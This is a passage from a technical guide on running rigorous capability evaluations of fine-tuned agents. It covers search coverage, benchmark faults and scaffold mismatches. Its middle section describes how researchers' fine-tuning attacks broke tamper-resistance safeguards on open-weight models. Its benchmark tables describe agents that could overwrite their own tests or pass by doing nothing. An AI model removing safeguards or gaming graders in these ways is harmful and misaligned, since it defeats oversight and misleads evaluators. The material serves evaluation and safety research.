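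These figures apply only to the range that the evaluator searched. Suppose LoRA needs a learning rate near 0.0001, but the evaluator searches from 0.000001 to 0.00002, which might be sensible for full fine-tuning. All sixty trials could then fail. The result also depends on how the evaluator samples the range. If the evaluator draws learning rates evenly between 0.000001 and 0.001, about 90% of them will be above 0.0001. Drawing them evenly on a logarithmic scale reduces that to about a third, which leaves more trials for the lower rates.

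The evaluator also has to decide whether to try new settings or repeat earlier ones with new seeds. Suppose 5% of settings can work, and each of those succeeds with half of all seeds. Trying 60 settings with one seed each would produce at least one success 78% of the time, compared with 45% for 12 settings with five seeds each. It is therefore better to try many settings first, then repeat the few most promising ones.

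### Would more search still help?

Most sweeps produce a range of scores, which contain more information than a count of successes. Dodge and colleagues' method in *Show Your Work* (2019) uses them to estimate the best score an evaluator should expect from a given number of random trials. Sort the validation scores from N trials from lowest, y₁, to highest, y_N. The expected best score from n trials is then

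E(n) = Σ yᵢ · [(i/N)ⁿ − ((i−1)/N)ⁿ].

The bracket is the probability that yᵢ is the highest of n scores drawn at random from the list, with repeats allowed.

For example, two evaluators each run eight trials, and both get a best score of 20%. The first evaluator's scores are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 20. The second's are 12, 15, 17, 18, 18, 19, 20 and 20.

| Number of trials | First sweep, expected best | Second sweep, expected best |
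|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 17.4% |
| 2 | 8.4% | 18.7% |
| 4 | 11.9% | 19.5% |
| 8 | 15.6% | 19.9% |

In the first sweep, each doubling of the number of trials adds about three or four points, so the evaluator should keep searching. In the second, the last doubling adds less than half a point, so more trials from the same range probably won't help much. A different range or a different kind of training still might.

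The method doesn't forecast results beyond the trials already run. Its curve can't rise above the best score seen so far, so it always flattens eventually. If every trial scores zero, the curve is flat at zero however poor the search was, so the coverage formula is the better guide in that case.

Small samples can also mislead. In the first sweep above, one lucky trial produced most of the apparent improvement. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) compared two types of text classifier using 25 trials of each. One sample suggested the second type would eventually overtake the first, and another suggested it never would. They recommend plotting confidence bands around the curve.

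The three researchers' 2025 paper goes further and forecasts the effect of more search from the first 48 trials. It relies on a regularity near the best settings. Ignoring random variation, the share of settings that score within a distance d of the best possible score is proportional to

d^(γ/2),

where γ is roughly the number of settings that really matter. Halving the remaining gap therefore takes about twice as many trials if two settings matter, but eight times as many if six do. Lourie and colleagues confirmed the pattern with 1,024 training runs in each of three experiments. None of the three involved RL or agents, so an evaluator should check the forecast against a few later trials before relying on it.

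### What tests of safeguards reveal about search

Attempts to make open-weight models resist harmful fine-tuning provide the closest evidence on how easily a search can miss training settings that work. To show that a safeguard works, its developers fine-tune the protected model in various ways and report that it stayed safe. An evaluator who concludes that a model cannot be trained to do a task makes a similar argument.

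Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested a safeguard called TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Its developers had tried 28 attacks, most of them fine-tuning with different settings, and claimed that it could resist up to 5,000 training steps. The protected model scored about 25% on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, the same as guessing. Qi and colleagues repeated three of the fine-tuning attacks. In the original tests, two of these had not raised this score and the third had raised it to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack with five random seeds, the best run of each exceeded 60%, close to the unprotected model's score.

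The other safeguard, RepNoise, had been tested with even less variation. Its developers' code didn't shuffle the training data, so repeating an attack gave the same result. When Qi and colleagues turned shuffling on, the strongest of five runs at each of two learning rates did almost as much damage as it would have to an unprotected model.

They then made a small change to one of the attacks on TAR. They raised the learning rate to its full value over 100 steps and then gradually lowered it, instead of raising it over 30 steps and holding it there. The original attack sometimes failed, but the new one worked consistently. With the original settings, the training log showed the loss jumping in the first few steps, probably because very large updates had damaged the model. That jump pointed to a fix that none of the 28 attacks had included.

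Qi and colleagues' results are now dated, but the problem extended beyond two safeguards. Casper and colleagues note that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while outside testers had confirmed resistance to only several hundred training steps. One step can use dozens of examples, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) replaced hand-picked attacks with systematic sweeps. They ran 40 trials for almost every combination of 21 models and nine attacks, using software that chose new settings based on earlier results. For every model, including five with added safeguards, the strongest attack scored above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1.

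They allowed up to 1,024 training steps because some models learn slowly, and they varied the chat template as well as the usual numerical settings. In a separate experiment on one Llama model, adding two more optimisers (the algorithms that turn gradients into weight updates) to the search didn't improve the best result. However, each version of the search had 70 trials, so adding optimisers also left fewer trials for each one. Increasing the data from 64 examples to 3,000 raised the best result from about 0.63 to about 0.70.

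A sweep can't show what would happen beyond the limits it keeps fixed. Hossain and colleagues tuned a safeguard called Booster to resist a weak attack, which was limited to at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. When they searched again for the strongest attack on Qwen3-8B within those limits, the harmfulness score was 0.07, but against the full-strength attack it was at least 0.82. Someone who had swept every setting except the number of steps and the data might have called the safeguard a success.

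The result also depends on the score used to choose between settings. When Hossain and colleagues chose settings only for harmfulness, one attack cut Qwen3-8B's score on a test of general knowledge from 59% to 18%. They therefore excluded settings that lowered this score by more than a tenth. An evaluator who trains away a model's refusals before teaching it to act as an agent needs a similar check.

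These studies mostly concern refusals and factual knowledge, so their numbers don't transfer directly to agentic training. Some safeguards deliberately make training unstable, so an ordinary model may be less sensitive to the learning rate. Results on long agentic tasks may also depend more on the limits set for each attempt. But the same mistakes in searching for training settings could happen just as easily in agentic training.

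### The cost of a full sweep

At $50,000 per agentic RL run, 60 trials would cost $3 million, which is a fair reason not to require 60 full runs. But attackers have to pay for their searches too. An attacker with $1 million could afford 20 runs and, if 5% of settings work, would have a 64% chance of finding one that does. An evaluator who takes the attacker view would need to search at least as widely.

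Experience also reduces the number of trials a search needs. If the evaluator knows enough about similar models to choose a range in which 30% of settings work, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten trials will use a working setting. But outsiders can't easily check whether the range was that good.

Testing settings on a smaller model works best for the learning rate within one model family. Thinking Machines fitted a formula that predicts the best rate from the model's width, but the formula needed different exponents for Llama and Qwen. A small model that almost never succeeds is a poor guide to group size or task difficulty, because every setting will look equally bad. Other problems appear only at scale, such as the loss of precision that hurt Khatri and colleagues' larger model but hardly affected their smaller one.

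**Using shorter runs.** A short run can rule out settings that crash or make the loss jump, as in the attack on TAR, but it is less reliable for choosing among the rest. Thinking Machines found that the best LoRA learning rate was about 15 times the full fine-tuning rate in runs of under about 100 steps, compared with ten times in longer runs. An evaluator relying on a short sweep could therefore choose a learning rate about 50% too high. Short runs also can't identify the best LoRA rank, because the learning curves for different ranks are almost identical at first. The evaluator should test several of the leading settings in longer runs.

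Reusing a training recipe from a sibling model is most convincing when the two models share a family, a size and a similar success rate before training, and when the recipe has already produced a large gain on comparable tasks. Reproducing that gain first would also serve as a positive control. A setting's appearance in many papers is weaker support. *T$^2$PO* and *Dr. MAS* both fix the learning rate at 0.000001 to compare algorithms fairly, which doesn't establish that it is the best rate for a new model. Even closely related models can respond differently to the same training. Hossain and colleagues found that chat training made Llama models slightly easier to turn harmful but Qwen models slightly harder.

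An evaluator who has the budget for only a few runs can still report the range searched for each setting, how they chose the trials, the number of trials and seeds, and every validation score, including those from runs that crashed. Researchers have often left this information out. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 language-processing papers from 2018 and found that 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the search ranges. OpenAI's account of tuning gpt-oss also leaves out these details.

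## Were the tasks solvable and correctly graded?

A hyperparameter sweep normally uses the same tasks in every trial. If those tasks are faulty, for example because their tests reject correct answers, all sixty trials can fail whatever the learning rate, and the coverage formula will make the result look like strong evidence against the model.

### Faulty tasks and faulty graders

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) sets two requirements. Task validity requires that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the evaluator wants to measure. Outcome validity requires that the grader passes an attempt if and only if the attempt completed the task.

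Faulty tasks and faulty grading can each make the score too low or too high. An agent that has the ability will still fail a task that relies on a dead web page, and one that lacks it can pass if the answer is in a file it can read. A grader may reject a good answer because of its format, or accept a bad one because it never checks the part that is wrong. Faults in either direction do harm during training, but in the final test, those that lower the score are the main risk to a conclusion that the model lacks the ability.

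Zhu and colleagues turned the two requirements into a checklist. For tasks, it asks whether the instructions state the tool versions, whether the sandbox clears everything left over from earlier attempts, whether the agent can reach the answers, and whether the environment will still work the same way later. The questions about grading depend on the method:

- A grader that matches text should accept equivalent wording and should not pass an agent that lists every possible answer.
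- Unit tests need human review and a measure of how much of the code they exercise.
- A grader that inspects the final state of a system should recognise every state that a real success could produce.

A last part covers reporting, including whether the benchmark's makers publish scores for people and for trivial agents.

Zhu and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found faulty tasks in seven, faulty grading in seven and gaps in the reporting of all ten. The table gives the main errors they measured, along with one from CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark some of the same researchers built.

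| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench (airline customer service) | Some requests are impossible on purpose, and an agent passes these if it leaves the database unchanged | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer (software jobs) | The agent can overwrite the tests of its own work | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench (GPU programs) | Random tests change the numbers but never the shape or memory layout of the data | Overstates correct programs by 31 points |
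| CVE-Bench (attacks on websites) | The grader looks for a delay command in the database log without checking that it ran | Overstates success by 32.5 points |
| WebArena (tasks on websites) | An AI judge accepts an empty reply when the expected answer is "N/A", and text matching ignores irrelevant extras | Overstates success by 1.4–5.2% |
| OSWorld (browser tasks) | Websites changed after release and broke 13 of 46 tasks | Understates one agent's score by 28 points |

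Only the OSWorld fault understates the agent's ability. The 28-point figure is the largest drop that 13 broken tasks out of 46 could cause, so it implies that the agent would have solved all 13.

Even the small WebArena error could matter to an evaluator. In Hahm and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-7B gained only about four points on WebArena-Lite. If that smaller set has the same faults, they could account for much of the gain. Cybench, which OpenAI used to decide when to stop training gpt-oss, did better. Its tasks specify the answer format, the answers are too complex to guess, and the agent can't directly reach the container that holds them.

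### Correct work that graders rejected

Other audits have found more faults that hide a model's ability. SWE-bench Verified, the 500 software problems on which Peng and colleagues tested their agent, came from a clean-up in which three experts reviewed each candidate problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's further audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

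The reviewers found that 82 of these problems (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. In 49 of them, the tests required one specific implementation. For example, one test imported a function called get_annotation, which wasn't mentioned in the problem description. In another 26, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a code change that had fixed three.

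OpenAI didn't publish corrected scores, but its figures allow a rough estimate. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so an agent that solved everything else would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. If Peng and colleagues' agent, which scored 67.5%, solved none of the faulty problems, it solved about 81% of the other 418.

Some agents still solve faulty problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes. A model that hadn't memorized such details would do worse even if it were just as good at programming.

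CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data, had a different grading fault. In 2025, Nicholas Carlini ran Claude Opus 4.5 on it with a new scaffold and got a score of 78%, but he noticed that the grader had marked some good answers wrong. The benchmark's team reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that nine tasks were faulty. They regraded eight as correct and removed one that needed a dataset no longer online, which raised the score to 95%.

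The team had run each task three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval. The standard interval for three runs is

m ± 4.97·s,

where m is their mean and s their standard deviation. If all three runs gave exactly the same number, s was zero and the interval shrank to a single value. An agent could then fail because of a tiny rounding difference. Some other tasks were ambiguous, and the grader rejected valid readings of them.

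These faults were much less apparent when the team built the benchmark, because the best agent scored only about 20%. They became clear once an agent could reach correct answers in ways the team hadn't expected. Likewise, an evaluator may find nothing wrong with the grader when the starting model is weak, and the grader may then start rejecting correct work just as the fine-tuning begins to succeed.

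An agent can score 38% on the airline part of τ-Bench by doing nothing, and it can also fail tasks that it handled correctly. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined runs by 13 models and found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine tasks, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's written policy. Another eight had ambiguous instructions, and the other eight had database or grading errors.

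They measured pass^5, the chance that an agent succeeds at a task five times in a row. Removing the faulty tasks, which made up half the benchmark, raised the average from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the original figure understated performance by nearly half. These averages imply a pass^5 of only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks.

An agent that does nothing gets the same result every time, so its pass^5 would be 38%, well above the original average for the real agents. Errors in opposite directions favour different agents here, so they don't cancel out.

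Kirgis and colleagues also cite a scoring bug that METR reported in HCAST, its set of software, machine learning and hacking tasks. The bug led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. Kirgis and colleagues list it among problems found by analyzing run logs, but they don't explain what the bug was or how METR calculated the 16%.

### Correcting the score

Suppose a fine-tuned model completes 45 of 100 tasks, and the evaluator then discovers that 40 of the tasks are impossible. The model has completed 45 of the 60 that it could have, or 75%. In general,

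corrected score = successes on sound tasks / number of sound tasks.

If a score of 50% would be dangerous, the correction moves the model from below that threshold to above it. An ordinary confidence interval on the uncorrected score does not account for this. The 95% interval is about 36% to 55% for 45 successes in 100 tasks, but about 63% to 84% for 45 in 60.

The correction assumes that the impossible tasks, once repaired, would be about as easy as the others. The model's score on the repaired set could be anywhere from 45%, if it still failed all 40, to 85%, if it solved them all. The evaluator can narrow that range only by repairing the tasks and running them again.

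False successes need the same treatment. If nine of the 45 successes came on tasks that a do-nothing agent also passes, removing those tasks from both the successes and the total leaves 36 out of 51, or 71%.

Few evaluators can afford six engineers per task, but a small random sample of the failures may be enough. If 8 out of 20 sampled failures involve impossible tasks, the best estimate is that 22 of all 55 failures do, which gives a corrected score of 58%. The 95% interval for the share of failures with impossible tasks is about 22% to 61%, so the corrected score would be between 51% and 68%. Even this small audit would put the model above the threshold. The evaluator should also check a sample of the successes, because auditing only the failures can't lower the score.

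A higher success threshold requires a benchmark with fewer faulty tasks. If 2% of tasks are impossible, a model that solves half of the rest scores 49% instead of 50%, which hardly matters. But METR (2026) notes that a benchmark with that many faults would be useless for measuring 99% reliability, because no model could score above 98%.

### What faulty tasks do to training

In RL, the model learns nothing from impossible tasks. If 40% of the training tasks are impossible and all tasks get the same number of rollouts, 40% of the rollouts are wasted.

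Impossible tasks also limit the average reward. If 40% of tasks are impossible and each success earns a reward of 1, the average can't rise above 0.60. A model that had learned to complete 95% of the solvable tasks would level off at 0.57, just 0.03 below the maximum. The evaluator might then add rollouts, reset the optimiser and preserve entropy, see almost no gain, and wrongly conclude that the model had reached its limit, when the impossible tasks were holding the reward down.

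An average success rate of 57% could come from 60 tasks near 95% and 40 at zero, or from 100 tasks all near 57%. Plotting each task's success rate would show which. The first pattern is a reason to inspect the tasks at zero before changing the training.

A grader that rejects correct work does more damage, because it trains the model to avoid that work. Suppose three of the eight rollouts in a group repair a program correctly. With a sound grader, GRPO gives each of the three a weight of about +1.29. If the tests accept only the one that happens to use a particular function name, that rollout gets about +2.65. The other two correct repairs get −0.38, the same as the five real failures, so training makes those two repairs less likely.

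Rewarding bad work can be worse still. On tasks like those in τ-Bench's airline set, an agent that always does nothing earns an average reward of 0.38. If the model under test starts out attempting every task and succeeding at 20%, it can raise its average reward from 0.20 to 0.38 by learning to do nothing. The reward curve would then level off, and the evaluator could easily take that to mean the model had learned all it could. On a sound test, the trained model would score close to zero.

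SFT has a similar problem when the evaluator uses the grader to choose which transcripts the model will imitate. If the grader passes faulty work, the model learns to produce it.

### Checks to make before the run

The evaluator should start by running a known correct solution to each task in the same sandbox, with the same grader and time limits that the agent will face. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends this because it shows that the task is solvable and that the grader works. Rerunning these solutions shortly before the test would have exposed CORE-Bench's missing dataset. Running each one several times also catches tests that pass or fail by chance.

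A reference solution can't reveal tests that are too narrow, because it is usually the solution the tests were built around. Every problem in SWE-bench Verified comes with the original programmer's fix, which passes the tests, yet OpenAI found 82 faulty problems. The evaluator therefore needs another solution from somebody who has seen only what the agent will see. Anthropic similarly says that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on an attempt and should be able to pass the task themselves. Its example of a bad task is one where the agent has to write a script but isn't told where to save it, and the tests check only one location.

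Next, the evaluator should confirm that an agent that does nothing fails. This check takes little effort and would have immediately shown that such an agent passes 38% of τ-Bench's airline tasks. Other crude agents are also worth trying, such as one that tries to overwrite the tests or one that copies the whole database into its reply, which passes another 2% of the airline tasks. In some tasks the right outcome is to change nothing, as when a customer demands a refund that the policy forbids. The evaluator can keep such a task but also require the agent to look up the booking and give the correct reason for refusing.

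A person or a stronger model should complete the task under the same limits as the agent. METR generally gives its human testers the same instructions and tools as the agents. A success by someone with an extra day or better software is much weaker evidence that the test is fair. Every model scored zero on OpenAI's cyber ranges without hints, so a human success under the same limits would have helped show that the ranges were solvable.

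Checking tasks with a stronger model costs less than checking them with people, and it can expose grading faults that the model under test is too weak to reach. But the evaluator has to check how the stronger model succeeded. GPT-5.2 solved 31 nearly impossible problems in SWE-bench Verified. If it had been used to check the benchmark, those successes would have made the problems look fair. An evaluator testing the strongest model available will usually have to rely on people.

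After a pilot run with several models, someone should inspect every task that none of them solved. Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks that had success rates below 5% across all agents, and also looked for tasks on which the more capable agents failed more often than the weaker ones. That reversal can indicate a faulty task or grader, because a hard task should favour the stronger agent.

Suspiciously easy tasks need checking as well. On CVE-Bench, agents consistently succeeded at one type of attack, which required them to make a website contact a forbidden server. Zhu and colleagues found that the agents could pass by contacting the server themselves. Preventing this cut success rates by 10%.

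### Using a model to find the faults

Kirgis and colleagues also tested whether AI models could do this inspection. They gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the transcript of a failed run, the airline's policy and the answer key. The models had to flag a task if the agent had obeyed the policy and reasonably followed the customer's instructions, and a fault in the task best explained the failure. The researchers compared the flags with their own manual review, and with an earlier review by a team at Amazon:

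| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Faulty tasks found, out of 25 | Sound tasks flagged, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 9 |
| Amazon team | 24 | 20 | 4 |

The models missed very little but raised many false alarms. Their detection rates may be slightly overstated, because Kirgis and colleagues had an initial set of automated flags before they checked the tasks by hand. The manual review is also an imperfect standard, since it differed from the Amazon team's on nine of the 50 tasks.

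False alarms are a bigger problem when fewer of a benchmark's tasks are faulty. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tasks are faulty and GPT-5 performs as it did here. It would flag 46 of the faulty tasks and 456 of the sound ones, so about 9% of its flags would be right. Newer models would probably do better, but for now an evaluator should use the flags to decide which tasks a person reads first, not to remove tasks automatically.

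OpenAI automated a different check, for tasks that models have already seen in training. It had GPT-5 question three other models about each SWE-bench Verified problem for up to 15 turns, trying to get them to recall the solution. All three models reproduced the original fix or details of the problem for at least some tasks. An evaluator could use the same method to decide whether a stronger model's success is good evidence that a task is fair.

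### Telling a hard task from a broken one

Anthropic says that when a frontier model fails a task 100 times out of 100, the task is most often broken. Such a task is worth inspecting, but the failures alone are a poor reason to discard it. METR found that a GPT-5 agent failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. People had completed most of METR's tasks, so many of the ones the agent always failed were presumably hard rather than broken.

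Running more attempts can't distinguish an impossible task from a very hard one if they all fail. After 100 failures in a row, we can be 95% confident that the model's success rate is below about 3%, but that would be true in either case. Failures by a small open model are even weaker evidence that a task is impossible, because such a model may fail every attempt at a task that a frontier model can easily solve.

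Suppose that only 15 of the 40 tasks in the earlier example are impossible and the other 25 are just hard. The corrected score is then 45 out of 85, or 53%. An evaluator who discarded all 40 would report 75%, and would have removed the hard tasks, which were probably the most like a serious attack. If evaluators discarded every task a model failed, every model would get a perfect score.

The evaluator should discard a task only after finding a specific fault that would stop a capable agent from passing. Examples are a correct solution that the grader rejects, a missing file, and an instruction with two reasonable readings of which the grader accepts only one. If reviewers can't agree, the evaluator should keep the task and report the score with and without it. It helps if the reviewers don't know how the model did on each task, because reviewers who expect a particular verdict may find faults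 more readily in the tasks it failed than in those it passed, or the reverse.

The rule can be looser for training tasks. The filter Peng and colleagues used for RL would have removed hard tasks along with broken ones, but this didn't distort the final score because the test used different tasks.

Repairing test tasks is usually better than removing them. The repairs in Terminal-Bench 2.1, for example, preserved its hard tasks. Removing tasks also makes the test smaller. If an agent solved 40% of τ-Bench's 25 sound airline tasks, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 23% to 59%, which is too wide to show that the agent was below a 50% threshold.

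## Did the test use the format the model was trained on?

Even when the tasks are sound, a well-trained model can fail because it learned to act in one format and the test uses another. Peng and colleagues measured how much this can matter. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on about 12,000 successful software repairs each, with the same teacher model and the same settings. One copy learned from transcripts recorded in mini-swe-agent, a minimal scaffold. The other learned from transcripts recorded in OpenHands, which has more elaborate tools. They then tested each copy in both scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified:

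| Source of the training transcripts | Tested in mini-swe-agent | Tested in OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| OpenHands | 28.0% | 53.5% |

After training on mini-swe-agent transcripts, the model solved 57.9% of the tasks in mini-swe-agent but 19.0% of the same tasks in OpenHands, where the original model had scored 22.0%. An evaluator who tested only in OpenHands would probably have concluded that training had achieved nothing.

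### One tool call in two formats

When an agent uses a tool, the model writes a request in a particular layout, and a parser in the scaffold turns that text into an action. Suppose the agent wants to save a two-line file called notes.txt. Alibaba's Qwen3 models write the call in JSON, a common format for structured data, as the prompts in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) show. The newer Qwen3.5 models use nested tags, which *Reframe* (2026) reproduces. Here is the same call in both layouts, where each row stands for one or more tokens:

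| Qwen3 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|
| A marker that opens a tool call | The same marker |
| A line break | A line break |
| An opening brace, then "name": "write_file" | A tag that opens the function write_file |
| "arguments", then a second opening brace | Nothing |
| "file_path": "notes.txt" | A tag that opens file_path, the text notes.txt, and a closing tag |
| "content", then both lines of the file in one pair of quotation marks, with a backslash and an n for the line break | A tag that opens content, the two lines as they will appear in the file, and a closing tag |
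| Two closing braces | A tag that closes the function |
| A marker that closes the call | The same marker |

The two sequences are identical until the third row. There, a model fine-tuned on the Qwen3 layout will almost certainly write an opening brace. A parser written for the Qwen3.5 layout then finds no function to run, so the log records a failed action even though the model chose the right tool and file. Models from other families can differ from the first token, since Mistral and Granite models open a call with their own markers.

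### How the formats can differ

The chat template is the most common source of trouble, because everything the model reads passes through it. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to run Kimi K2, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, on vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models. On 4,000 requests, the model produced 1,286 valid tool calls on Moonshot's own service but only 218 on vLLM.

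The engineer found three bugs. The first ended the prompt after the user's message, without the tokens that open the assistant's turn, so the model continued the message instead of answering it. The second was in the template, which printed a scrap of program code when an earlier message was empty. The third was in the parser, which expected every call to have an identifier in one exact form. The model sometimes copied identifiers in another form from the conversation history, and the parser then discarded calls that were otherwise correct. After the fixes, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007.

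Similar bugs have appeared with later models. Fireworks AI, a company that hosts open models, reports in *The Benchmark Gap* that a bug inserted the word "none" into Kimi K2.5's prompts. For Kimi K3, Moonshot replaced the usual text template with a program that writes the exact control tokens, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026).

Tool and argument names can also cause failures, even when the layout is right. During tests of *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, the model sometimes called an argument `date_of_birth` when its name in the tool was `dob`. Fixing this raised accuracy on the single-turn part of BFCL, a test of tool calling, from 74.65% to 76.98%.

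Another difference is whether the model can still see its earlier reasoning. Many recent models reason before each tool call, and some rely on that reasoning later in the task. But the most widely used programming interface for chat models had no way to send it back, so many scaffolds dropped it. MiniMax (2025), a Chinese developer, measured the effect on its M2 model:

| Test | Earlier reasoning kept | Earlier reasoning dropped |
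|---|---|---|
| Tau² (customer service) | 87 | 64 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 75.7 | 67.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.4 | 67.2 |

An evaluator who checked only the software tasks would have thought the difference hardly mattered.

Length limits can also differ between training and testing. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) found in *DCAS* that two fine-tuned models at first failed completely in Claude Code because their context lengths conflicted with a ceiling built into the scaffold. After a workaround, they scored 33.4% and 50.8% on SWE-bench Verified. But a longer limit at test time isn't always harmful. Peng and colleagues trained their agent on transcripts of up to 64,000 tokens and allowed 128,000 in the test, and it still did well.

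Scaffolds also shorten what the agent reads, for example by cutting long tool outputs or deleting old screenshots. If the training transcripts contain every output in full, the model never learns to ask for the missing part. Peng and colleagues avoided this problem with their web-browsing agent by making a separate training example for each turn, containing only the recent screenshots the agent would have at that point in a real run.

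A mistake in the loss can teach the wrong behaviour even when the training text is formatted correctly. If the loss includes the tool outputs, the model learns to write them itself. If it leaves out the token that ends the agent's turn, the model may not learn to stop after a tool call. Either way, the model may invent a result instead of waiting for the real one, and a reader of the transcript could easily mistake this for poor reasoning.

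The hardest mismatch to see occurs when text is tokenised again, because the same text can correspond to different tokens. A model might write "unlock" as "un" and "lock", while the tokeniser would turn the finished word into a single token. If the scaffold stores the agent's reply as text and that text is later retokenised, the model reads a sequence it never wrote. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* explains that this can make the tokens used in RL updates differ from the ones the model sampled. Training then adjusts the probability of tokens the model didn't sample, in addition to any rounding differences between the training and inference engines. NVIDIA's documentation describes the same loss of information between model calls.

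Reapplying the chat template on every call adds further changes. LMSYS (2026), a group that develops software for running models, warns that the template may trim spaces or alter escape characters, and that a new message partway through a task can make the template delete reasoning the model has already written. Saving and reusing the original token IDs avoids most of these changes.

### Why a 2% error rate can ruin a long run

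Suppose an agent would solve a share s of its tasks if every tool call worked. If each call parses with probability p, a run needs n calls, and any bad call ends the run, the measured score is

s · pⁿ.

With s = 60%, p = 98% and n = 50, only 36% of runs get through without a bad call, and the score is about 22%. Fifty calls is a realistic length, since Peng and colleagues' training transcripts averaged 47.5 turns. The share of runs with no bad call falls quickly as tasks get longer:

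| Calls that parse | 10-call runs | 50-call runs | 100-call runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |

The rows cover error rates that occur in practice. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* compares companies and programs that run Moonshot's models, using 4,000 requests for each. In November 2025, the share of valid tool calls for one version of Kimi K2 ranged from 72% to 100%. For Kimi K2 Thinking, one provider reached 98.96%. At that rate, only 59% of 50-call runs would have no invalid calls. At another provider's rate of 95.74%, only 11% would.

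These errors reduce success most on the longest tasks, which are often also the hardest. If 98% of calls avoid them, the agent keeps 82% of its successes on 10-call tasks but only 13% on 100-call tasks. Success would also fall with task length if the agent lost track of long tasks, so an evaluator can't tell from that trend alone which problem the agent has.

The formula underestimates the score for most modern scaffolds, which return an error message and let the agent try again. If the second attempt were independent of the first, only one call in 2,500 would fail twice, and the score would rise to about 59%. But a model that has learned the wrong layout will tend to repeat it. If retries fix only half of the bad calls, the score is about 36%. Retries also use up the agent's limited turns.

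### Imitating other agents or practising in the test scaffold

A mismatch is most likely after SFT on other agents' transcripts, because somebody else chose the tools, the template and the limits. Developers of open software agents mostly collect their transcripts in OpenHands. Thangarajah and colleagues took several such agents, along with others trained differently, and tested them on SWE-bench Verified in four scaffolds. Three of the rows concern the same base model:

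| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, before this training | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego, trained in OpenHands | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| Nex-N1, trained on several formats | 50.5% | 50.8% | 26.2% | 15.6% |

In OpenCode, SWE-Lego did worse than the original model because the parser couldn't read its calls, and most runs contained no usable action. In mini-swe-agent, it scored almost 30 points higher than the original model, although it hadn't been trained in that scaffold. Much of what it had learned carried over when the scaffold could read its output.

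Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the differences between scaffolds to fine-tuning, because the scores of models that were not fine-tuned varied by fewer points. This is only partly convincing, because Qwen3-32B, which was not fine-tuned, started with a lower score and so had fewer points to lose. It lost 72% of its OpenHands score when it moved to mini-swe-agent, while the fine-tuned SWE-Lego lost 29%.

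They also argue that models mainly fail to transfer planning habits, such as how long to explore before changing any code. Asking two of the fine-tuned models to write a plan before starting raised their scores by about two points, far less than the 29 and 35 points they lost between OpenHands and mini-swe-agent. Plans from Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised another model's score by 15 points, but a plan from a stronger model can also contain part of the solution. Planning habits may explain some of the gap, but the evidence that they explain most of it is weak.

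Peng and colleagues also found that the loss can go beyond syntax. Scale-SWE, which scored 64.0% in OpenHands, produced only malformed calls in the two other scaffolds they tried. OpenSWE-32B wrote valid calls in all three, but its score fell from 62.4% in OpenHands to 3.6% in Kimi-CLI. Their own agent, trained on transcripts from two scaffolds, still scored 45.0% in Kimi-CLI. So an evaluator can't rule out a mismatch just because the calls parse.

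RL inside the test scaffold removes most of these differences. The model trains with the same tools, template and limits it will have in the test, and it loses the reward when a bad call ruins a run. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two coding models whose RL runs use the same tool interface and chat template as the finished product. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) also describes penalising the specific tokens that make up an invalid call.

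RL may also produce habits that transfer better. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) compares SFT and RL on tasks where an agent has to build a machine learning model and submit its predictions. In a scaffold neither version had trained in, the 30-billion-parameter SFT model produced a valid submission 17.7% of the time, compared with 83.9% for the RL model. A valid submission can still be a poor one, so this measure is closer to format-following than to skill. *Harness-S* (2026) also found that gains from RL carried over to a different scaffold, though scores were lower than in the training scaffold.

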